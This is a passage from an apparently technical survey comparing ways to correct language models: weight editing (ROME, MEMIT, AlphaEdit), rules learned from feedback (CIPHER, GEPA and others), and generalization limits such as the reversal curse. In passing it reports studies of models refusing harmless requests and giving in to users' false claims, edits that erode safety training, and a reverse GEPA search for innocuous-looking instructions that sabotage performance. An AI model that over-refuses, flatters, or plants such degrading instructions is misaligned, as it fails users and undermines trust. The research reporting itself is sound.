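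MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, six in GPT-J. The update to the first is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the update to the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the prompt was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the same edits were made one by one with ROME, accuracy was 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

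Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid the compromise between old and new facts in *AlphaEdit*. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and construct a projection P that removes any part of an update that would affect those keys. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, so

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the preserved keys produce the same values as before. A further term in the calculation discourages changes to facts from earlier edits.

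Suppose the company wants to protect the damage deadline, whose key is (0.6, 0.8). The update can then use only the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). If the refund period must still reach (0, 1), each key's share of the change becomes its first number minus 0.75 times its second. The share is 1 for the refund period and 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for the damage deadline. But delivery time, which ROME left unchanged, now moves by −0.75 times the change. This example leaves out AlphaEdit's usual limit on the size of the update.

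The protection therefore covers only the keys in K₀, and the results for other keys can be worse than before. In two dimensions, protecting a second, independent key would leave no direction free for an edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but 100,000 facts may use nearly all of them to some extent. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the preserved keys barely use it, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

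They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100.

| Method | New fact, original wording | New fact, other wording | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

These scores record which of two answers the model finds more probable, so guessing would give 50%. AlphaEdit did far better than the older methods, and the model's results on six general language tests held up through 3,000 edits, but its score on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 20 points.

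### How standard tests flatter the methods

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such results hold in ordinary use. The researchers assembled 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct answers that models had got wrong. On average, the methods scored about 96% under the usual editing test and 39% under realistic conditions. Scores on two older editing datasets also fell sharply, so harder questions were not the main cause of the drop.

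The usual test helps the model in four ways. It uses the editor's exact question, with no surrounding instructions. It replaces any wrong word with the right one before the model continues, a practice called teacher forcing. It also gives partial credit for matching words and cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one.

Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model begins with "Pablo". The test replaces that with "Horacio", the model continues with "Coppola", and the answer gets half credit, even though a user would have seen a wrong name.

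The researchers removed these aids one by one, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a restricted form of fine-tuning.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| An instruction accompanies the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
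| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The last change worsened the results the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model generated "April 1st", followed by the claim that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

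The overall average somewhat understates how well ROME and MEMIT performed. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the six methods averaged 38.5%, but this includes 1.2% for GRACE and 21.6% for WISE, which store new facts in added modules. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Even at those rates, there would be a large risk that the assistant gives customers a wrong or garbled answer about the refund period.

### Damage from edits in sequence

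A company that receives corrections over months may want to edit the same model repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues used ROME or MEMIT to make 1,000 corrections one at a time, the edited models answered at most 0.2% of the corrected questions correctly under realistic conditions. They also kept less than 3% of their answers to unrelated questions.

No other method did well on both the corrections and the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the corrections right. FT-M averaged 40.5% on the corrections, but the three models it edited kept only 0.4% to 20.4% of their unrelated answers.

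Each edit slightly changes the values of other keys, including those of earlier edits, and the errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues observed this with five batches of 20 MEMIT edits. The first batch worked well at first but failed more often as later batches were added, and the later batches were less successful from the start. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already shown that edits made one at a time to GPT-J increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts, although MEMIT erased just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

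Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit for this problem, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one only 48% to 49% of the time in all four models, which is no better than guessing. GPT-J returned to 97.8% after 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan could not explain this recovery, which may be a measurement error.

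The damage extended beyond the edited facts. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. After roughly 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. A company could therefore weaken its assistant's safety training by updating facts.

How well AlphaEdit works also depends on how the model is built. It worked very well on Qwen2.5-3B. After 2,000 edits, 99.8% of the new facts were preferred, and the score on neighbouring facts fell by only 4 points. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, fewer than half of the edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in these models' layers break the assumptions behind AlphaEdit's calculation.

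The edited models wrote incoherent text even where the probabilities looked right. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was AlphaEdit itself or a fault in its published code.

### When the question is negated

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They suspect that editing makes the model associate a name with an answer without teaching it the fact. One of their edits changes Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English. They then ask the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where almost any language except English would be acceptable.

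The researchers applied nine methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer.

| Dataset | MEMIT, plain question | MEMIT, negated | AlphaEdit, plain question | AlphaEdit, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
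| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Researchers also edited models with negated statements such as "is not English" and then asked the plain question. Models edited with MEMIT on CounterFact still gave the rejected answer 81.5% of the time.

The design of the edits helps explain this. A transformer processes text from left to right, so when it processes "Darrieux" it has not yet reached "is" or "is not". The edited layer produces the same new value at that token in either case, and the negation can affect only the processing of later tokens.

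Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact the edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated questions. Language models may also mishandle negation for facts they learned in ordinary training, so the fairest test would compare edited facts with those.

In a second test, which avoided negation, the researchers turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct questions but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements true. These failures involve the edited fact itself, rather than its consequences. An assistant with this problem could tell one customer that the refund period is 30 days and tell the next that it isn't.

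### Editing behaviour

ROME is suited to editing the refund period, which has a subject to supply the key and a short answer to supply the value, but not to adding an instruction like "Test queries before submitting them", which has no such subject or answer.

Researchers have tried to fit behaviour into the same form. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements and takes the key from the last token of the phrase describing an action. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats a moral dilemma as the subject and the agent's chosen action as the answer. In other edits, the action is the subject and a moral verdict is the answer.

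One study found that editing could steer an agent's response to a chosen scenario, and that changing the weights was generally more effective than putting an instruction in the context. But a single edit could also shift the agent's moral judgements in many other scenarios, for better or worse. That may suit a developer who wants a broad change, but not a company that wants to correct one behaviour without affecting others. The agents also responded to written scenarios, which is easier than maintaining a habit throughout a long task. Other researchers have applied AlphaEdit to experts' scores.

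He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *HeadEdit*. A model's last step multiplies its final hidden state, h, by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They observed that h often contains information about the right behaviour even when the model goes on to do the wrong thing. Their method adjusts h just before this step:

1. Collect pairs of good and bad answers to the same requests.
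2. Compare the final hidden states for each pair, and find the few directions, V, in which these differences vary most.
3. While the model writes, replace h with h − αVVᵀh at selected tokens.

An α between 0 and 1 weakens the part of h that lies along these directions, an α of 1 removes it, and an α above 1 reverses it. The adjustment has the same effect as temporarily editing the final matrix, but the stored weights never change, so HeadEdit is closer to methods that adjust a model's internal state during a run than to ROME.

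The researchers tested the method on three faults: refusing harmless requests, calling tools unnecessarily and giving in to users' false claims. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 11.0 percentage points in all nine combinations of fault and model. In Qwen3-4B, unnecessary tool calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%, and the share of correct decisions about whether to use a tool rose from 57.0% to 66.1%.

The share of correct decisions matters too, because a method can reduce unnecessary calls by suppressing all calls. In a Llama model, one rival method cut unnecessary calls from 100% to 5.8%, but the share of correct decisions fell from 63.2% to 41.1%. According to He and colleagues, HeadEdit adds almost no computation and causes no systematic loss of general ability.

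By contrast, the company's database assistant uses its tools too little. HeadEdit might help if the company built pairs of sessions, one with a test query and one without, but He and colleagues did not try this. The method also needs a set of such pairs, so it loses the advantage of starting from a single correction.

### What advocates of editing answer

Yang and colleagues present their results as evidence that model editing has been poorly tested, and they still consider efficient changes to the weights worth pursuing. Advocates can add that much of the drop in accuracy under realistic conditions came from answers that ran on too long. In the 3,000-question experiment, ROME's answers were right 78.3% of the time when the test cut them at the correct length. A developer could shorten answers automatically, but wouldn't know the right length in advance, and shortening them would only hide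 a side effect of the edit.

Their main answer to the damage from sequential edits is AlphaEdit. Its scores held up through about 3,000 edits on the models it was designed for, and a company that changes a few dozen policies a year might never reach that number. But those scores come from the lenient kind of test, and the incoherent text appeared after only 2,000 edits. The company could also keep a list of its corrections and apply them to the original weights in one batch whenever the list changes. MEMIT worked best this way in Yang and colleagues' tests, but with 1,000 corrections, no batch size they tried reached 30% under realistic conditions.

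An obvious remedy for negated questions is to include them when calculating the edit, so that the model learns when not to give the new answer. Liu and colleagues doubt that such repairs are enough. They argue that editing is precise because it acts on one decisive token, and that for the same reason it doesn't respond to the rest of the sentence.

Advocates can also pursue the same goal with fine-tuning, which in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* scaled far beyond the point where AlphaEdit failed. Whichever technique a company uses, it should check the edited model's complete written answers, including those to negated and true-or-false questions, before release.

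## The case for turning feedback into written rules

A written rule is much easier to inspect than a change to a model's weights, which nobody can read. To find out what a weight edit did, a company has to question the edited model at length. If the engineers' complaints become the rule "When the user is an engineer, answer in three sentences or fewer," an engineer who disagrees with it can narrow or delete it.

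A rule can also cover more cases than an example because it states the general point, here in about 15 tokens. And since the rule is ordinary text, the company can reuse it when it switches to another model, whereas a LoRA adapter works with only one model.

Turning feedback into rules is difficult because users seldom state the rule themselves. They shorten a draft or pick one answer over another, and someone has to infer the general preference behind the edit or choice.

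### From feedback to a rule

Most systems that learn rules follow some version of this procedure:

1. Gather feedback, and record who gave it and about what.
2. Have a language model propose general statements that would explain it.
3. Test each statement on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in writing it.
4. Keep the statements that help, and revise or drop the others.
5. When a new request arrives, retrieve the rules that apply to it and put them in the context.

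Suppose four engineers have each cut down a long answer about code. A model reads the edits and proposes two rules, "Keep answers to technical questions short" and "Keep answers to engineers short". Both explain all four edits. The company then tries them on 20 past requests for which it knows what the user wanted. If the assistant follows each rule perfectly, these are the results:

| Held-out requests | Wanted | Right under the "technical questions" rule | Right under the "engineers" rule |
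|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from engineers, technical | Short answer | 5 | 5 |
| 5 from engineers, other topics | Short answer | 0 | 5 |
| 5 from customers, technical | Full answer | 0 | 5 |
| 5 from customers, other topics | Full answer | 5 | 5 |

The first rule gets 10 of the 20 cases right, the same number the assistant would get with no rule, so the company drops it. But if the held-out cases had all been technical questions from engineers, both rules would have scored perfectly, so the test has to include cases from people who never complained.

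A search for similar text would miss a rule for engineers when an engineer asks about annual leave, because the question looks like anybody else's. To find the rule, the system has to look up the user's role.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for testing advice on cases other than the one it came from. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, they trained one model to write advice for another, whose weights stayed fixed. In two text-based puzzle games, the advice carried over to new games much better when they rewarded the writer for success on other games instead of on the game the advice came from. In mathematics there was little to carry over, because each problem already states everything the solver needs.

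### Rules from a user's edits

People often correct a draft before they use it, which gives the system feedback at no extra effort. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turn these edits into rules with an algorithm called CIPHER:

1. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and the preference it stored with each.
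2. A language model merges these into one description of what the user wants and writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
3. If the user changes little, CIPHER stores the same description with the new document. If the user changes a lot, the model writes a new description that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores that instead.

The researchers ran this for 200 rounds on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails. GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on where the document came from. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER had no access to the document's source. The table gives the total number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced, so lower is better.

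| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, revised every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five past edits in the prompt as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five stored descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails, and a version with a different search model reached 73% for emails. It also used well under half the tokens of the method that put past edits in the prompt. However, the second row shows that for summaries, using one rule for every kind of document was worse than using no rule.

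CIPHER's descriptions were often wrong. For summaries, the description it used was closer to the user's true preference than to the other four possibilities only 48% of the time. CIPHER also doesn't test descriptions on held-out cases or delete any, so a bad description stays in the store, and later edits can only add a better one beside it. Users can view and change the descriptions, but nobody tested whether they would do so.

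Only small checks involved people. Gao and colleagues asked seven evaluators to compare 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the examples method.

### Rules from comparisons

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead start with people's choices between pairs of answers and search for a list of at most n principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices as often as possible.

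A model reads each comparison and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. For each comparison, a model then judges whether each remaining principle favors the first answer, favors the second, or doesn't apply. The algorithm keeps the principles that favor the preferred answer most often, after subtracting the times they favor the other one, and drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons.

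The researchers tried this on a public dataset of human comparisons, using 65 to find principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices, so a constitution made little difference. They then reversed every choice to get preferences the model did not share. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance. Rules can be reused with another model, but only if that model can follow them. Claude models followed the reversed principles better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, though the principles lost some of their effect.

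Testing and filtering the principles was the most important part of the procedure. Without it, results fell on every dataset and were no better than chance on the reversed choices.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote a three-principle constitution for each of two users, one from 9 comparisons and the other from 12. Each constitution improved predictions of its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user. There were too few comparisons to hold any back for testing, so some of the improvement may come from fitting those particular choices.

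The method can also expose preferences that a company would not want to train on. Some of the constitutions favoured verbose or redundant answers. In more than 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, the overly long answer won about 57% of the time. A reward model would learn this bias too, but a person could not simply read and delete it there.

A principle can predict someone's choices without being the reason for them, and several different lists of principles may predict those choices equally well. The innovativeness reviewer could at least read the inferred list and compare it with the criteria they would state. The researchers concede that a reward model may be the better choice where accuracy matters most and data is plentiful.

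### Rules from better and worse attempts

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but replaces its numerical advantages with words. A language model summarises each attempt, explains why the good ones succeeded and the bad ones failed, and condenses the explanation into a short lesson, called a "semantic advantage". The model then adds, deletes or modifies entries in a list of lessons, or leaves the list unchanged. The list goes into the prompt for the next round, and the weights never change. Like GRPO, the method learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same.

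The main experiment used 100 mathematics problems, with five attempts at each and three passes through the set. It took six hours and cost about $18. The table shows average scores on two sets of competition problems that were not used for learning. All the models could run code.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 | $18 |
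| Qwen3-32B | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 | $3 |

The researchers contrast the $18 with about $10,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights, which ended with lower scores than DeepSeek. This comparison makes the lessons look more effective than they were, because DeepSeek's high final score comes mostly from the ability it had before the lessons. The $10,000 of training raised a Qwen model from 29.6 to 67.0 on AIME 2024, a gain of 37 points, while the lessons added fewer than 5 points to any model in the table. The lessons give a strong model a small improvement for very little money, without access to its weights. Each later answer cost more, about $0.02 a problem compared with $0.005 for the smaller trained model.

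Comparing attempts seems necessary. Lessons that DeepSeek wrote without learning from any attempts did not help. The AIME 2025 score rose only to 69.3 with one attempt per problem instead of five, and only to 68.9 without the correct answers to learn from.

The method also raised DeepSeek's score on a web-searching test from 63.2% to 67.8%. The weaker QwQ-32B's score fell from 27.5% to 25.5% on a subset of 51 questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the method needs a capable model, which is plausible, but the drop is only one question.

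Written lessons for different tasks are also easy to keep apart. Training a Qwen model's weights on mathematics lowered its web-search score from 31.9% to 18.3%. If the mathematics lessons are written down instead, a company can leave them out of a web-search prompt.

### GEPA and its comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, rewrite whole prompts instead of keeping a list of lessons. GEPA starts with a pool that contains one simple prompt, and then repeats these steps:

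1. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on a few tasks. Record the model's reasoning, its use of tools, its scores and any written error messages.
2. Have a language model read the record, work out what went wrong and revise the prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

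A system that always revises its best prompt so far can get stuck on it, so GEPA chooses among all prompts that achieve the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that do so on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still contribute a lesson that no other prompt contains. On four tasks, this selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

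The resulting prompts are mostly general advice. One prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching twice, includes an instruction to look for the missing link in the second search instead of paraphrasing the original question.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts on each task, and GEPA made between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
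|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

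GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, though only narrowly on LiveBench-Math, and lost clearly on AIME. GEPA used most of its attempts to score prompts on the validation set, and the lessons came from 79 to 737 attempts. The evidence would be stronger if GRPO had worked better in general. It gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so a better-tuned run might have closed part of the gap. However, the researchers got a similar result when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

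Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also worked on another model. Reused unchanged, they raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2, so the reused prompts gave about three quarters of that improvement.

Much of this evidence doesn't involve human feedback:

| Method | What it learns from | Source of the feedback in the experiments |
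|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Edits to drafts | GPT-4 as the user, with a few people in small checks |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Choices between two answers | Mostly people |
| Training-Free GRPO | Groups of attempts | Comparison with known answers |
| GEPA | Attempts, scores and error messages | Automatic scoring |

GEPA could also use people's written explanations of their ratings, as its developers point out. But the benefit may be smaller where reviewers disagree or change their minds than for mathematics answers and search results, which are easy to check.

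### When a rule passes the test and is still wrong

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried GEPA and SkillOpt on two newer models. SkillOpt makes small edits to a document of advice and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. Both methods started from a one-line prompt. The table shows the change in score on questions that neither method had used, and the effect of a human-written prompt.

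| Test and model | GEPA | SkillOpt | Prompt by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |

The HotpotQA results look very different from GEPA's original gain of 20 points. In the original experiment, though, the model had to search for its documents. Here the relevant paragraphs were already in the prompt, and the model scored about 82 out of 100 with the one-line instruction, so there was much less for a rule to fix.

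The gain in mathematics was real but narrower than it looks. The researchers examined the 18 answers that GEPA's prompt turned from wrong to right on DeepSeek. In 12 cases the model had originally run out of space before giving a final answer, and in the other 6 it had given the correct answer in the wrong format. They found no case where the new prompt corrected visibly faulty reasoning. A rule like this could help the database assistant, which needs a better procedure more than new knowledge. The result is weaker evidence that written rules can teach a model to judge proposals.

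SkillOpt's failure on DeepSeek shows how a bad rule can pass testing. The rule encouraged fuller phrases, so the model might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the expected answer was "8,211". It raised the score on the selection set by 0.8 points but lowered it on new questions by 6.2 points.

A gain of 0.8 points meant very little, because SkillOpt had tried 20 edits on the same 100 questions. Even if none of the edits had any real effect, one of them would probably look good by luck. The size of the best lucky gain is roughly

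(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of test cases, k is the number of candidates, and σ measures how much the change in score varies from case to case. With σ at 0.323, n at 100 and k at 20, this comes to about 7.9 points. Testing on 400 cases would halve it. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, and a large gain is no guarantee either. On Qwen, a SkillOpt edit gained 15.6 points on the selection set, and the resulting document lost 3.2 on new questions. A company that chooses among many rules therefore needs a further set of cases, which it saves for a final check.

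Rules drawn from very few cases cause other problems. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) describes how a list of rules can swing back and forth when a model rewrites it after each odd failure, and how new fixes can overwrite advice that had been working. Its remedies include reflecting on several failures at once and retrying old failures after each change. Similar problems arise as a list grows over months.

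Human reviewers can't always predict a rule's effect by reading it, either. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking instructions that make a model perform worse. One such instruction added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request for a mathematics answer in a set format. GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 76% to 10% because the model usually copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

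### Too many rules

Even a list of good rules can become too long to follow. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required opening word or a list of forbidden ones. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models' rates were also at or near zero with 80 rules. Changing the format of the list made little difference for most models. Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

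Perfect compliance is a strict standard. If a model breaks rules independently of one another, following all 40 rules 24% of the time means following each rule about 96% of the time. Missing one word in an essay may not matter, but breaking a rule about refunds could cost a customer money.

Weaker models struggle with much shorter lists. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints. With eight constraints, one model met each about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. The strongest model met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that compliance dropped in nearly all models beyond 15 constraints, and that a constraint's position in the list affected whether models followed it.

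These tests are harder than what most companies face, because in them nearly every rule applies to every answer. A rule about refunds is irrelevant to a question about database queries, and retrieval can leave it out. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave an older model, GPT-4o mini, rules for replacing one word with another to measure how the number of places where rules apply affects its performance. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

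Rules can also contradict each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random. With one instruction, three models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of its instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. No model could have followed them all, because an answer in JSON, a strict data format, can't also contain the headings that other instructions required. But models also failed to follow some compatible pairs, such as writing exactly five bullet points and including a section on assumptions, which they never did together.

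The company's rules "Keep answers to engineers short" and "Always explain the refund rules in full" might conflict when an engineer asks about a refund. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority and write that down. Anand and Chattaraj had a language model group the instructions, merge those that overlapped and note which should take priority when two conflicted. With lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, and made no reliable difference for Sonnet. GPT-5-mini still broke about two thirds of the instructions when there were 20.

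Repeating the rules near the end of the context can also help. In one experiment that Kutomanov reviews, users added as many as six requirements during a conversation, and restating them all at the end raised compliance by an average of 22 points.

A company should use a program to check whether answers follow its rules where it can, for example by counting the sentences in each answer to an engineer. In another experiment from the same review, models received ten instructions at once. A language model judged that 65.7% of the answers followed all ten, while a program found that only 21.3% did.

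## How far each kind of correction spreads

A new employee who hears that the refund period is now 30 days will accept a kettle bought 20 days ago, can answer the reverse question ("What can customers do within 30 days?") and will leave the 14-day limit for reporting damage alone. Advocates of the four routes disagree about which comes closest to this. On generality, or applying a correction to related cases, most of the evidence favours putting the correction in the context over changing the weights. Locality, or leaving other cases alone, is less settled, because a comment in the context can easily affect cases it shouldn't.

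### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each worded in 30 ways.

When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of new questions that also gave the description first. When the training sentences gave the name first, the model never supplied the right name from the description, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders did not help.

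A similar pattern appears with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

The usual training loss explains much of the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" lowers −log P(B | A), and that loss does not include P(A | B). When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to both halves of it, and Berglund and colleagues found no reversal curse in that case.

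Word order affects instructions too. Llama models trained on sentences of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" later answered the questions correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 7% for "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". A company that trains on written policies might do better with "When the user is an engineer, be brief" than with "Be brief when the user is an engineer", though that is a guess from an experiment on short questions and answers.

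One remedy is to train in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained on every text twice, once with the words reversed but names kept intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. Another is to train the model to fill in blanked-out parts of sentences. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that a Gemma model trained this way answered 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, but 0% if the training never blanked out the name. The model's internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts, so a company that changed the fact again might have to correct both.

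Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that a model represents a person one way when reading the name and another way when predicting it, and never connects the two. In their experiments, small transformers learned reversal well when each person had a single symbol, but scored 0% when names were made of pieces shared with other names, as human names are.

### The same facts in context and in training

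A fair comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning has to give the model the same information both ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented facts that the model could not have seen before. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, omitting some when the set was very large. They then tested the model on conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

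On the celebrity facts from the reversal curse experiments, the model was almost always right with the documents in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning still beat chance on these, perhaps because word associations alone sometimes lead to the right conclusion.

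The largest test described 110 categories of animals and objects, using made-up words for everything. Putting the documents in context still worked better than fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right this time, probably because they could infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may connect them with birds, even if it never saw "eagles are a type of bird". When the documents gave only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly and context hardly helped.

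The advantage of context also depends on the model and the material. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the documents in context than after fine-tuning. The larger version did much worse on the celebrity reversals when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. The experiments covered only one model family, and in most of them the model chose from given answers instead of writing its own.

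Models also struggle with long contexts. Wang and Sun gave o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro arithmetic problems spread over about 400 to 6,500 facts in the prompt. A small, specially designed model that stored the facts in its weights did better, and its lead grew with the number of facts. Ordinary transformers failed at the same task, so the result supports redesigning models more than fine-tuning current ones.

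Lampinen and colleagues also tested an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, which is more like the database habit than the refund period. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning with only a few examples, while fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

The same study uses context to improve fine-tuning. Before training, a model reads the documents and writes rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which developers add to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as context on the celebrity reversals and better on several other tests. For the refund period, a model with the notice in its context could write "A customer may return a kettle after 20 days" and "Thirty days is the limit for refunds", and the company would train on those sentences too.

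### Thinking before answering

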